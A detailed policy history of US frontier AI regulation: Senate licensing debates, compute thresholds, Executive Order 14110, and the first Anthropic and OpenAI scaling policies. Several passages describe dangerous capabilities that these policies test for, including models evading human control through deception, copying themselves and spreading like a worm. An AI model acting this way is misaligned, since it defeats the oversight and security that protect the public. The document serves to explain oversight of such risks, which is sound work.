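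Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient for every problem, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. For example, he did not want to move drug approvals from the FDA to a new AI agency, and said existing regulators would have to learn to assess AI in their own fields.

Hawley pressed Smith on what Microsoft would do voluntarily. Microsoft let children use its Bing chatbot from about the age of 13, and Hawley asked Smith to commit on the spot to raising the limit, and later to excluding everyone under 18. Smith would not, because he thought a supervised chatbot could help a teenager learn algebra. When Hawley said that this amounted to "Trust us", Smith replied that he was not asking for trust and that this was why there was a licensing obligation. His point about algebra was reasonable, and refusing to make company policy during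 a hearing is not bad faith, but he had answered a question about what Microsoft would do now by citing a legal obligation that, as Hawley pointed out, did not exist.

Jon Ossoff asked whether the law should cover whichever models are the most powerful at a given moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith said that people in industry, government and universities were still working on this. GPT-4 was expensive to make, so regulators would have only a few models like it to watch. But he imagined an academic building a small open-source model that does only four things well, one of which is helping to create a virus. A threshold based on size or general ability would miss that model unless it was set so low that it might also require licences from many people who, in Smith's view, did not need one.

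Ossoff also asked whether the licence would be for training a model, selling access to it, or using it in a product. The framework is ambiguous, since it applies to companies "developing" models but calls for tests before deployment. Smith answered that the licence should mostly cover deployment, and that companies might also have to notify an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. He compared a future "GPT-12" to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before an airline can fly it.

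Earlier he had compared the licence to a driving licence, which shows that a person is competent and lets them drive almost any car, whereas an aircraft certificate covers one design. The framework's conditions are closer to the driving licence because they concern the company's programmes. A company that met them once might release further models without new approval, unless Congress required separate approval for each model, as Smith's GPT-12 would need.

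Nobody at the hearing settled what the penalties would be. The framework sets no penalty for training or releasing a model without a licence, and it does not mention suspending or withdrawing licences. A fine large enough to deter a small company might not deter Microsoft.

Dally thought the level of regulation should depend on the consequences of a mistake, so an AI system that chooses a medical procedure needs more scrutiny than one that controls a building's temperature. He accepted that high-risk sectors might need enhanced licensing, but he dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction. He also doubted that a country could control the creation of models, because people can train them in a data centre anywhere and most finished models fit on a large USB drive. Nvidia had an obvious interest in opposing limits on training or chip exports. The point about portability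 is still sound, and it favours regulating deployment. But regulating deployment does not address the theft of a model before its release, and Anderljung and colleagues gave that risk as one reason for licensing development.

Hartzog supported licensing but worried that Congress would stop too soon. In his *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he called audits, transparency rules, ethical principles and similar steps "half-measures", which are necessary but can persuade legislators they have done enough. He wrote that companies' ethical principles can delay laws by giving an illusion of progress. A voluntary policy could substitute for law in this way.

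He saw a licence as a way to make companies justify a system before it enters the market, and he also supported strong liability and outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition. His warning about box-checking also applies to the framework itself, because a licence that depends only on having a risk programme and a testing programme could become a formality.

John Kennedy of Louisiana doubted that the Senate was ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He expected "baby steps" and suggested starting with his own short bill, under which consumers would learn when content came from an AI system and who owned it.

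### Objections to a licensing body

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued that the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license AI firms properly. It offered its work with the AI Incident Database, which catalogues harm done by AI systems, as a starting point. Past incidents are a good guide to the risks of facial recognition, because the next wrongful arrest will probably resemble the last one, but they are of little use for pandemics started with a model's help, where a regulator would want to act before the first case.

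The Center for AI Policy agreed that a bill needed specific criteria, but thought Congress could write starting thresholds and let the oversight body adjust them as algorithms improved. To limit the agency's workload, it also proposed a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection or self-driving vehicles. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the senators' second group of companies, because supporters of licensing were using "high-risk" to mean two different things. A self-driving car can kill people without causing a catastrophe, and Dally would have wanted more scrutiny for it.

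Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), a mostly Stanford group, made the fullest case against acting quickly in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. They argued that licensing might not be feasible. It would need a dedicated agency, clear criteria for applicants and standards for evaluating models before release, all of which would take months or years to establish. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government. A company could avoid a threshold by building several models just below it and combining their outputs. A new agency would also have to take powers from existing regulators or coordinate with them, and the scholars expected disputes over jurisdiction.

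They suggested that the government begin by learning more. Companies would report harmful incidents and perhaps register their models under light requirements, and a public body would supervise private auditors, as one already does in American accounting. The framework also includes incident reporting, registration and audits, so the disagreement was mainly about whether to give officials the power to refuse licenses before they knew enough to use it well.

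Smith's answer about the FDA partly addresses this, because an agency limited to frontier models would take over little of existing regulators' work. The senators had also included high-risk uses, though, where the overlap would be large. As for the delay, the Center for AI Policy expected that catastrophic risks could arrive within three to ten years. If that was right, the years needed to build an agency were a reason to start in 2023. If the risks were further away, Congress had time to collect incident reports first. The shortage of experts is harder to answer, because a law would not have fixed it without much higher government salaries or help from outside testers.

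Open-source developers had more to lose from licensing, because a cautious regulator might refuse every irreversible release. Guha and colleagues feared that licensing would burden groups with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and concentrate the market. Writing about regulation generally in *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, the AI researcher Beren (2024) called a requirement of prior approval for everything "massively onerous". He credited open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety.

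In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, their letter to the company after its first LLaMA model leaked, the senators acknowledged that open access lets many more people find and fix a model's faults. Microsoft also asked Congress to consider how licensing would affect open-source models, but nobody proposed a rule that took this into account. A high threshold would have exempted most open-source projects in 2023, but the framework's only example of a covered model was GPT-4, which open-source developers were trying to match.

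### The bill due by the end of 2023

Blumenthal had told CTInsider that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of the year, Inside Privacy reported. At the hearing he hoped for legislation itself by then, and Quartz (2023) reported that he wanted to pass it. On 24 October the Center for AI Policy was still advising on what the legislative text would have to include, and the year ended without a licensing law. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as proposed but not enacted, using a copy collected in September 2024. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill to keep advanced models off the market until they met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

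## Registration and reporting above a compute threshold, July to October 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to license the developers of "sophisticated" models but did not say how officials would identify such models. In the summer of 2023, Anthropic and a group of policy researchers had already suggested measuring the computation used in training and setting a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden used the same threshold in an executive order on 30 October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it but not to obtain a licence.

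### Why compute became the trigger

A rule on developing models has to apply before there is a finished model to test. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper published in July 2023, Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors therefore looked for a definition that a company could apply to a model it was still planning. Such a definition has to be based on the model's inputs, which include data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest to measure. To compare the quality of companies' algorithms, a regulator would need information that is hard to interpret and that companies want to keep secret.

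Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects firms that can afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $100 million or more in computing alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar case for thresholds, arguing that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

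Researchers can use a model's training compute to forecast how accurately it will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting particular abilities, which can appear suddenly. Some think these jumps come from how the tests are scored. If only an exactly correct answer counts, a model that improves gradually will seem to leap from failure to success. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing measures, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often the ones that matter. A regulator who knows a model's training compute can therefore guess that it will be more capable than its predecessors, but not whether it will be able to design a pathogen.

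### *Frontier AI Regulation* and its building blocks

The white paper covered foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out devastating cyberattacks and evading human control. Anderljung and colleagues did not think any existing model had reached this level, but thought regulators should assume the next generation might.

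They thought such models would be hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. For example, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

The paper proposed three building blocks for regulation. The first was a process for writing safety standards, involving developers, academics, safety and ethics experts, and consumer representatives. The second was giving officials visibility into what developers were doing, through registration, mandatory reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was a way to make companies comply.

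Anderljung and colleagues also drafted some initial standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous abilities, bring in outside experts, and use the results to decide how to release it. If they found no severe risk, frontier regulation would add no restrictions. If the results were uncertain, the developer would monitor the model closely for perhaps a year. A model with some dangerous uses would need strong safeguards, such as checks on customers' identities. If the developer could not confidently control a severe risk, it should keep the model off the market, protect it from theft and consider deleting it. Anthropic's scaling policy, published two months later, also tied safeguards to levels of danger, but a public authority might enforce the standards proposed in the white paper.

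Licensing was the strictest of several options for compliance. Governments could start by encouraging voluntary certification. If that was not enough, they could create a supervisory authority that could name offenders, fine them and, in extreme cases, bar them from the market. Such an authority mostly punishes breaches afterwards, whereas a licence is meant to prevent them. There are precedents in the United States for requiring permission even at the development stage. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone can test it, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, go through security checks and accept inspections.

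Under the paper's conditions for the stricter options, regulators would need expert staff, and researchers would first have to develop much better tests. Rushed rules might become outdated and hard to change, and might slow safety research. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and governments could abuse the power to refuse them. Anderljung and colleagues thought governments could start on standards and visibility straight away, but were prepared to wait for evidence of large-scale risk before recommending licences.

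Eight of the 24 authors worked at AI developers. Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were at OpenAI (Hadfield was also at the University of Toronto), Joslyn Barnhart and Lewis Ho were at Google DeepMind, Eric Horvitz was at Microsoft, and Sara Hooker was at Cohere For AI, Cohere's research arm. Yonadav Shavit of Harvard worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI.

The paper did not commit the companies to anything. A note on its first page says that an author need not endorse every claim and that authorship does not imply an employer's support. The authors also disagreed about how to define a frontier model. The paper is good evidence that some policy staff at these companies took licensing seriously, but weak evidence of what their employers would support. Google had told the government only a month earlier that it did not want a "Department of AI".

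### What developers told the Commerce Department

Google had said this in response to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. On 13 April 2023 the agency asked the public 34 questions about holding AI developers and users to account, according to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* quotes the agency as being interested in both self-regulation and law. Anthropic and OpenAI replied in June.

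Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) asked the government to require developers to register large training runs. Before starting one, a developer would send its national government the model's type and size, the total compute, the expected completion date, a safety plan with a risk assessment, the procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the names of those responsible. The register would be confidential, because anyone who stole it could learn a lot. Anthropic thought the exact cutoff needed more discussion but suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as "a plausible bar for now" and as a rough trigger for audits.

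Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic argued against using compute thresholds to decide how strictly to regulate a model, because they go out of date quickly and can cover too many models or too few. It preferred testing directly for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money. These positions are consistent if the government uses compute to determine which training runs it learns about, and capability tests to determine how strictly to regulate the resulting models. Heim and Koessler recommended a similar approach a year later.

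Anthropic did not propose requiring a licence to develop or release models. Its advice mentions "licensing" in connection with intellectual property. But some of its other recommendations would have worked rather like a licence. Once there were enough good testers outside the AI companies, an advanced model would have to be tested by outside red teams before release. If a model crossed a risk threshold and its safeguards were inadequate, deployment would halt, regulators would review it, and the right safeguards would be determined "before allowing deployment".

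Anthropic did not say who would decide whether a model could be deployed. If the regulator decided, the proposal was a deployment licence for the most dangerous models, but if the company did, it was closer to a scaling policy with a legal duty to notify the government. Either interpretation is consistent with Amodei's July testimony, in which he asked for mandatory tests and audits without mentioning licences. Anthropic's public summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*, was worded slightly more softly than the submission, with "Establish pre-registration" instead of "Require pre-registration". This difference probably means little, because the detailed recommendations on the register were almost identical.

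OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models, in much the same terms as Altman's written answers to senators ten days later. OpenAI said the government might require a developer to register a training process that it expected to produce such a model, and to get a development licence to "create" one. It added that licensing the companies that supply computing power could help with enforcement.

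In July, Microsoft promised to support a licensing regime covering "secure development and deployment", but its president, Brad Smith, told the Senate in September that a licence should mostly cover deployment.

OpenAI was much less specific than Anthropic about who would have to register. It called the scale of its computing resources "a promising basis" for extra duties on companies like itself, but did not suggest a number. It described most of its proposals as things the government "could" require, and acknowledged many open questions about their design. The submission, Altman's written answers and *Frontier AI Regulation* all list the same four licensed industries in the same order. OpenAI staff presumably worked on all three documents, so the documents should not be counted as independent endorsements of licensing.

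Google's plan relied on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to advise existing regulators. NIST cannot enforce rules itself, a problem that the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out. Imbue, an AI company, analysed the consultation responses and found that companies and industry groups generally favoured self-regulation, and that those open to government rules usually wanted narrow ones. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more regulation than most of these respondents. NTIA's March 2024 report cited information about large training runs as an example of what companies might disclose to the government in confidence, though an executive order already required them to disclose it.

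### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" and owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023).

| What the rule covered | Threshold | Who had to report | What they had to report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Companies developing such a model or showing an intent to | Training activities and plans, security measures, who owns and holds the weights, red-team results |
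| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training | The same | The same |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Any company, person or organisation that acquires, develops or possesses one | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that can perform tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". *Frontier AI Regulation* contains almost the same phrase, and the drafters had probably read it. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. A company would find this definition hard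 to apply to a model it had not built yet, so the compute thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences might be dangerous at a much smaller scale. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10²³ FLOP would cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Read literally, though, the duty to report on models applied to "companies", so a university might have escaped it. Anderljung and colleagues had left specialised models out of their proposal because they thought more targeted laws would suit such models better.

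The cluster threshold was high. A cluster at the threshold could in theory complete a 10²⁶-operation run in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. The 53,000 A100 chips that could complete it in ten weeks have a combined speed of about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a sixth of the threshold. A company could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report, so officials could not rely on cluster reports to reveal a hidden training run.

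The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department decided otherwise, this meant a run above 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that met the cluster threshold, so companies would not have had to report a run on a slower cluster, however large.

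Red-team results were the most useful information for judging danger, but the order did not require companies to do any red-teaming. NIST had 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Anthropic had wanted outside red-teaming to be a condition of release.

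Section 4.2 also served as a register, because companies had to report planned training as well as finished models. It was not a licensing regime, because it set no standard that models had to meet, gave the Commerce Department no power to refuse, and did not require companies to wait for a reply before training or releasing a model. A developer could have reported alarming results and released the model the next day without breaking this part of the order. Officials would at least have known about the danger, and might have tried persuasion or looked for another legal power to intervene.

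The choice of law helps explain why the order went no further. Biden required the reports from American developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including powers to gather information. He therefore didn't need a vote in Congress, which had not passed a licensing or registration requirement. It would have been much harder to use the Act to make companies seek permission before releasing a commercial product. But the next president can undo an executive order, as President Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

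Of the white paper's building blocks, the order provided visibility and a start on standards, but almost nothing to make companies comply with those standards. It included much of what Anthropic had asked for on registration, at the threshold Anthropic had suggested, but not the licensing that OpenAI had sought.

### How thresholds age

As algorithms improve, a model below a fixed compute threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold automatically, using a formula based on new models' performance on standard tests, much as American law adjusts some sums of money for inflation.

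The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that at first covered only the world's largest model would by then cover models trained with a tenth as much compute as the new largest one, many of them from smaller firms.

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, and growth in compute is a reason to raise it. The threshold should fall if the aim is to find models with some fixed dangerous ability, but rise if the aim is to watch whichever few models are the most advanced. A threshold of 10²⁶ could serve both purposes in 2023, but it could not do so for long. The white paper reports a disagreement that was partly about this, with some contributors wanting to define the frontier by dangerous capabilities and others by whether a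 model went beyond existing ones.

The usual reply is that officials can change the threshold. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its conditions as needed, and the European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes. This is a good answer when a threshold becomes outdated slowly, provided officials know whether to raise or lower it and have the staff to keep up.

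It works less well against developers who gain capability without crossing the threshold. Ansari lists four ways to do this, described by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model that is already trained, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. A careful law could deal with much of the first three by counting all the compute behind a model, including that used for its predecessors. Anderljung and colleagues had worried about a similar case, in which one developer publishes a model just below the threshold and another trains it past that point. They suggested minimal rules on releasing models trained with as little as a hundredth of the threshold compute.

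Training-compute totals leave out the computation a model uses while answering, which a customer can increase long after the developer has filed its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the compute used in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, as an example of a proxy that has become unreliable. Computation at use has since become more important, as has reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The growth of reinforcement learning is a problem only for rules that measure pre-training alone. Biden's order covered all computing power used to train a model, so reinforcement learning would have counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Computation at use would not have counted, and Ansari found that the European threshold and Britain's voluntary approach also leave it out.

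Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the white paper, became a leading critic of compute thresholds. In Ansari's summary, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari also cites Pistillo and colleagues, who defend thresholds as a practical tool but want capability tests and monitoring after release alongside them. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, have worked out in detail how to measure and update cumulative training compute under the European law, but they still regard enforcement at the point of use as an open problem.

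The two sides disagree mainly about how many dangerous models a pre-screen would miss. Even Ansari calls thresholds "a useful pre-screen" and says they are necessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

A training-compute threshold would probably still catch the most capable models. Extra computation during use improves strong models as well as weak ones, and companies that can afford a lot of it can usually afford a large training run too. The models the threshold misses are more likely to be slightly behind the leaders, either built from other models with little computation or small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They may still be riskier than the leading models if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that regulators have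 also used thresholds based on a company's revenue or spending. These are harder to avoid by splitting up a training run, but would miss a small group with an unusually dangerous model.

How much these errors matter depends on what a developer must do once its model crosses the threshold. The developer of a harmless model would have some extra paperwork if the threshold triggers reporting, but could lose months waiting for permission it should never have needed if the threshold triggers a licence. Legislators can therefore set a reporting threshold low, accepting many false alarms so that fewer dangerous models fall below it. They have less room to set a licensing threshold low, unless capability tests quickly release harmless models from the process.

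## How the first scaling policies bound their authors, September to December 2023

A scaling policy is supposed to govern whether a developer releases a dangerous model. Biden's executive order left that decision to the developer, who could release the model the day after reporting on it. Anthropic adopted the first scaling policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the order, and OpenAI published its own on 18 December.

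METR, then called ARC Evals, published its guide to such policies on 26 September, having already advised Anthropic on its draft policy. The guide listed five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability included a way to prevent rushed or secretive changes to the policy.

A policy that covered all five could be very demanding. One of METR's examples is a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Criminals or terrorists could use it as a computer worm that might grow to millions of copies, so its developer would need very strong security and might have to stop further development to study the risk. For a model that could cause human extinction, METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely, because adequate safeguards could require advances in basic science.

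### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) limited version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophes that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic borrowed the policy's structure from American biosafety levels, which set stricter rules for laboratories that handle more dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a degree of dangerous capability with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures are mostly about security, because a thief could misuse a model that Anthropic never released. Deployment measures apply to anyone using the model, including Anthropic's own staff.

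| Level | Models it covers | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Those that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Those with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, filters, published model cards |
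| ASL-3 | Those that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or have low-level autonomous abilities | Security that terrorists and criminals probably could not defeat, and that states could defeat only at significant expense | Red-teaming in which experts fail to get catastrophic help; automated monitoring of use |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

In Anthropic's test for autonomy, testers would give the model tasks that a human expert could finish in two to eight hours, such as writing a worm that spreads to badly protected computers. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and would trigger the ASL-3 warning if it passed half the tasks. On Anthropic's five sample tasks, three successes in fifty attempts could trigger the warning. Anthropic set the threshold this low because it thought that if a model succeeded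 10% of the time, a developer could probably make it much more reliable.

The test for misuse was much vaguer. Anthropic would compare the model's help with what people could get from search engines and textbooks, but the policy did not specify which result on biological weapons would make the company stop, even though Amodei had told the Senate that these weapons were his most urgent concern. Anthropic was still working with biosecurity experts to decide which attacks to worry about and how to measure a model's contribution, and it acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer".

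Anthropic would determine a model's level by what the model could do after further work costing less than 1% as much as its training. It would ignore the model's refusals at this stage because a thief could remove them with more training. Red-teaming before deployment was a separate test, run with the safeguards on. Anthropic could therefore sell an ASL-3 model if world-class experts spent at least dozens of hours on each topic and still could not get seriously dangerous help. It doubted that a model could pass this test if the developer planned to publish the weights.

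### When Anthropic would test and when it would pause

Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed without recent improvements in training methods. If Anthropic trained a model with eight times the effective compute of the last one tested, it would have to run tests about halfway through training. The three-monthly tests were for improvements that need little extra training, such as giving a model new tools.

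Anthropic also wanted the tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the warning at about a sixth of the effective compute it would need to reach the next level. In the worst case, a model would narrowly miss triggering the warning at one test and have four times as much effective compute by the next. It would still need 1.5 times that amount to become dangerous, which would give the testers some time to work while training continued. But nobody could confirm the sixfold figure in advance, because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

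If a model triggered the warning and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause training and investigate. If it concluded that the test had been too cautious, it would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately restrict access to the weights, and a group including its chief executive and head of information security would decide whether to delete the weights.

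Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It described the commitment to pause more gently in its announcement than in the policy, and wrote that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause (Anthropic, 2023).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that no developer had published anything close to a responsible policy on which models to train, though Anthropic had something approaching one for deployment. This is a little harsh, since Anthropic did promise to pause training in some circumstances. But at ASL-3 the pause would end once Anthropic had good enough security and had defined ASL-4, so the policy did much more to delay the training of dangerous models than to prevent it.

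Anthropic had to define ASL-4 and its warning signs before it trained any ASL-3 model, and ASL-5 before any ASL-4 model, so there would always be a written limit for the level above the model in training. Anthropic said this was like "building the airplane while flying it", but it expected that detailed rules written in 2023 for much stronger models would soon be wrong. This is a reasonable argument for waiting, but waiting meant that Anthropic would write each new limit just when it was most eager to continue training. A licensing agency could also write its standards one level at a time, but it would have no model of its own whose training depended on them.

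### OpenAI's scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) uses a scorecard instead of a single safety level. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the weapons category, a model would rate medium if it gave experts meaningful help in making a known threat, high if it let someone with an introductory biology course make one, and critical if it let anyone make one.

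OpenAI would rate each category before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if every rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if all of those ratings were high or below.

Suppose a new model rated high for weapons before safeguards. OpenAI would have to strengthen its security against theft, and could not deploy the model until it had lowered the rating to medium, perhaps by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by limiting access to trusted users. If the model rated critical, OpenAI would also have to stop making it more capable until safeguards lowered the rating to high, though work to make it safer could continue. These restrictions would also apply if OpenAI forecast that a model would reach either level, so it might have to act months before the model was dangerous.

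OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, including whenever effective compute more than doubled, but its commitment to stop training was weaker. Anthropic said it would pause training if a model was about to reach ASL-3 and the security for that level was not ready. OpenAI promised to have stronger security by the time a model was rated high, but did not say it would stop training if it missed that deadline.

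In the summer, Senator Kennedy had asked OpenAI for a list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came closer to providing one than Altman's answer in June. One of its example tests is whether biologists with GPT and a search engine write better instructions for making a dangerous agent than biologists with only a search engine. But the sample scorecard has "X%" where the results would go, and OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative. The framework's risk categories included persuasion, one of the two dangers that Altman had named to Senator Ossoff, but OpenAI removed it in 2025.

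### Judging, amending and checking

The two policies can be compared by asking of each what one would ask of a licence.

| Question | Anthropic's version 1.0 | OpenAI's beta framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who judges whether a model is too dangerous? | Anthropic, which shares the results with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision |
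| Who can change the rules? | The board, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, unless the board reverses the change |
| Who outside can check? | Nobody by right; Anthropic suggested external audits only for ASL-4 | Independent auditors, as often as OpenAI decides |
| What does a breach cost? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty |

Anthropic could amend its policy only with "approval by the board of directors, following consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust", and it had to publish any change before putting it into effect. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, called the policy "a formal directive of its board" and said the board was ultimately accountable to the Trust.

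The Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the members' power to elect a growing share of the directors, reaching a majority within four years. Few companies accept this much independent oversight, but the Trust could not veto a change to the scaling policy, and it had little influence over the board in 2023. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the Trust was supposed to elect its first director that September, but the announcement came only in May 2024. Anthropic later announced that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined the board.

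A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, calls this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, from which ARC Evals takes its name. He had done much of the thinking behind scaling policies and had advised Anthropic on its autonomy tests. He was unusually well qualified to spot a bad decision, but he was also overseeing a policy he had helped to shape.

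OpenAI gave its chief executive more control. He or his delegate was the "default decision-maker on all decisions", and OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of the Safety Advisory Group that advised him. He could act without the group, which could not "filibuster". Any team could propose an amendment to the policy, with the evidence for and against it, and the proposal would go through the same process. The board could "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action", but OpenAI did not need the board approval that Anthropic required to change its policy.

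The board's power to overrule Altman was also less reassuring than it would have been two months earlier. TechFinitive's *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* pointed out that OpenAI had ousted him in November and reinstated him days later with a new board. The new directors may well have wondered how long they would keep their seats if they overruled him on something important.

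Both companies said from the start that they would revise their policies, and they did. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight later versions, the newest from July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after a model called Astra came close to the critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the first model to reach that level. Revising a policy does not necessarily weaken it, and a company that learns from its tests ought to change its policy. But a company can also rewrite a voluntary policy because it has become inconvenient, which a licence holder cannot do with the conditions of its licence.

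OpenAI's promise of outside checks was stronger than Anthropic's. Independent auditors would reproduce OpenAI's test results or review its methods. But OpenAI would decide how often this happened, and in its examples it assumed that "qualified and effective auditors can be found". Anthropic would publish its results where possible, but only after deployment, so the public would usually learn about a dangerous result too late to object to the release.

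Anthropic did more to make sure that its directors learned of problems. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report every quarter to the board and the Trust on how well the company was following the policy, including any deficiencies. Anthropic also had to let employees report breaches anonymously, but only once it reached ASL-3.

Neither company's policy gave an outsider any way to enforce it. Anthropic's policy required its contracts with distributors to impose the same or similar safety measures, so a distributor that ignored these could be in breach of contract. The policy gave nobody a comparable claim against Anthropic. Anthropic's main reasons to comply were its reputation, its staff's opinion of it and its leaders' own beliefs about the risks. These reasons can be powerful, but they are weakest when a competitor is about to overtake the company.

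### The exception for racing rivals

METR recognised that scaling policies might increase the danger if cautious developers stopped and reckless ones did not. Its escape clause let a developer keep scaling in that case, but only if the developer had already pressed hard for regulation and admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. The developer would also have to keep working with the authorities on immediate limits for every developer, including itself.

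To use this exception, a company would have to admit that its own models posed an immediate risk of catastrophe, which would alarm its customers and give legislators a strong argument for passing a law. A company that had spent the previous year lobbying against regulation could not honestly claim to have met the conditions.

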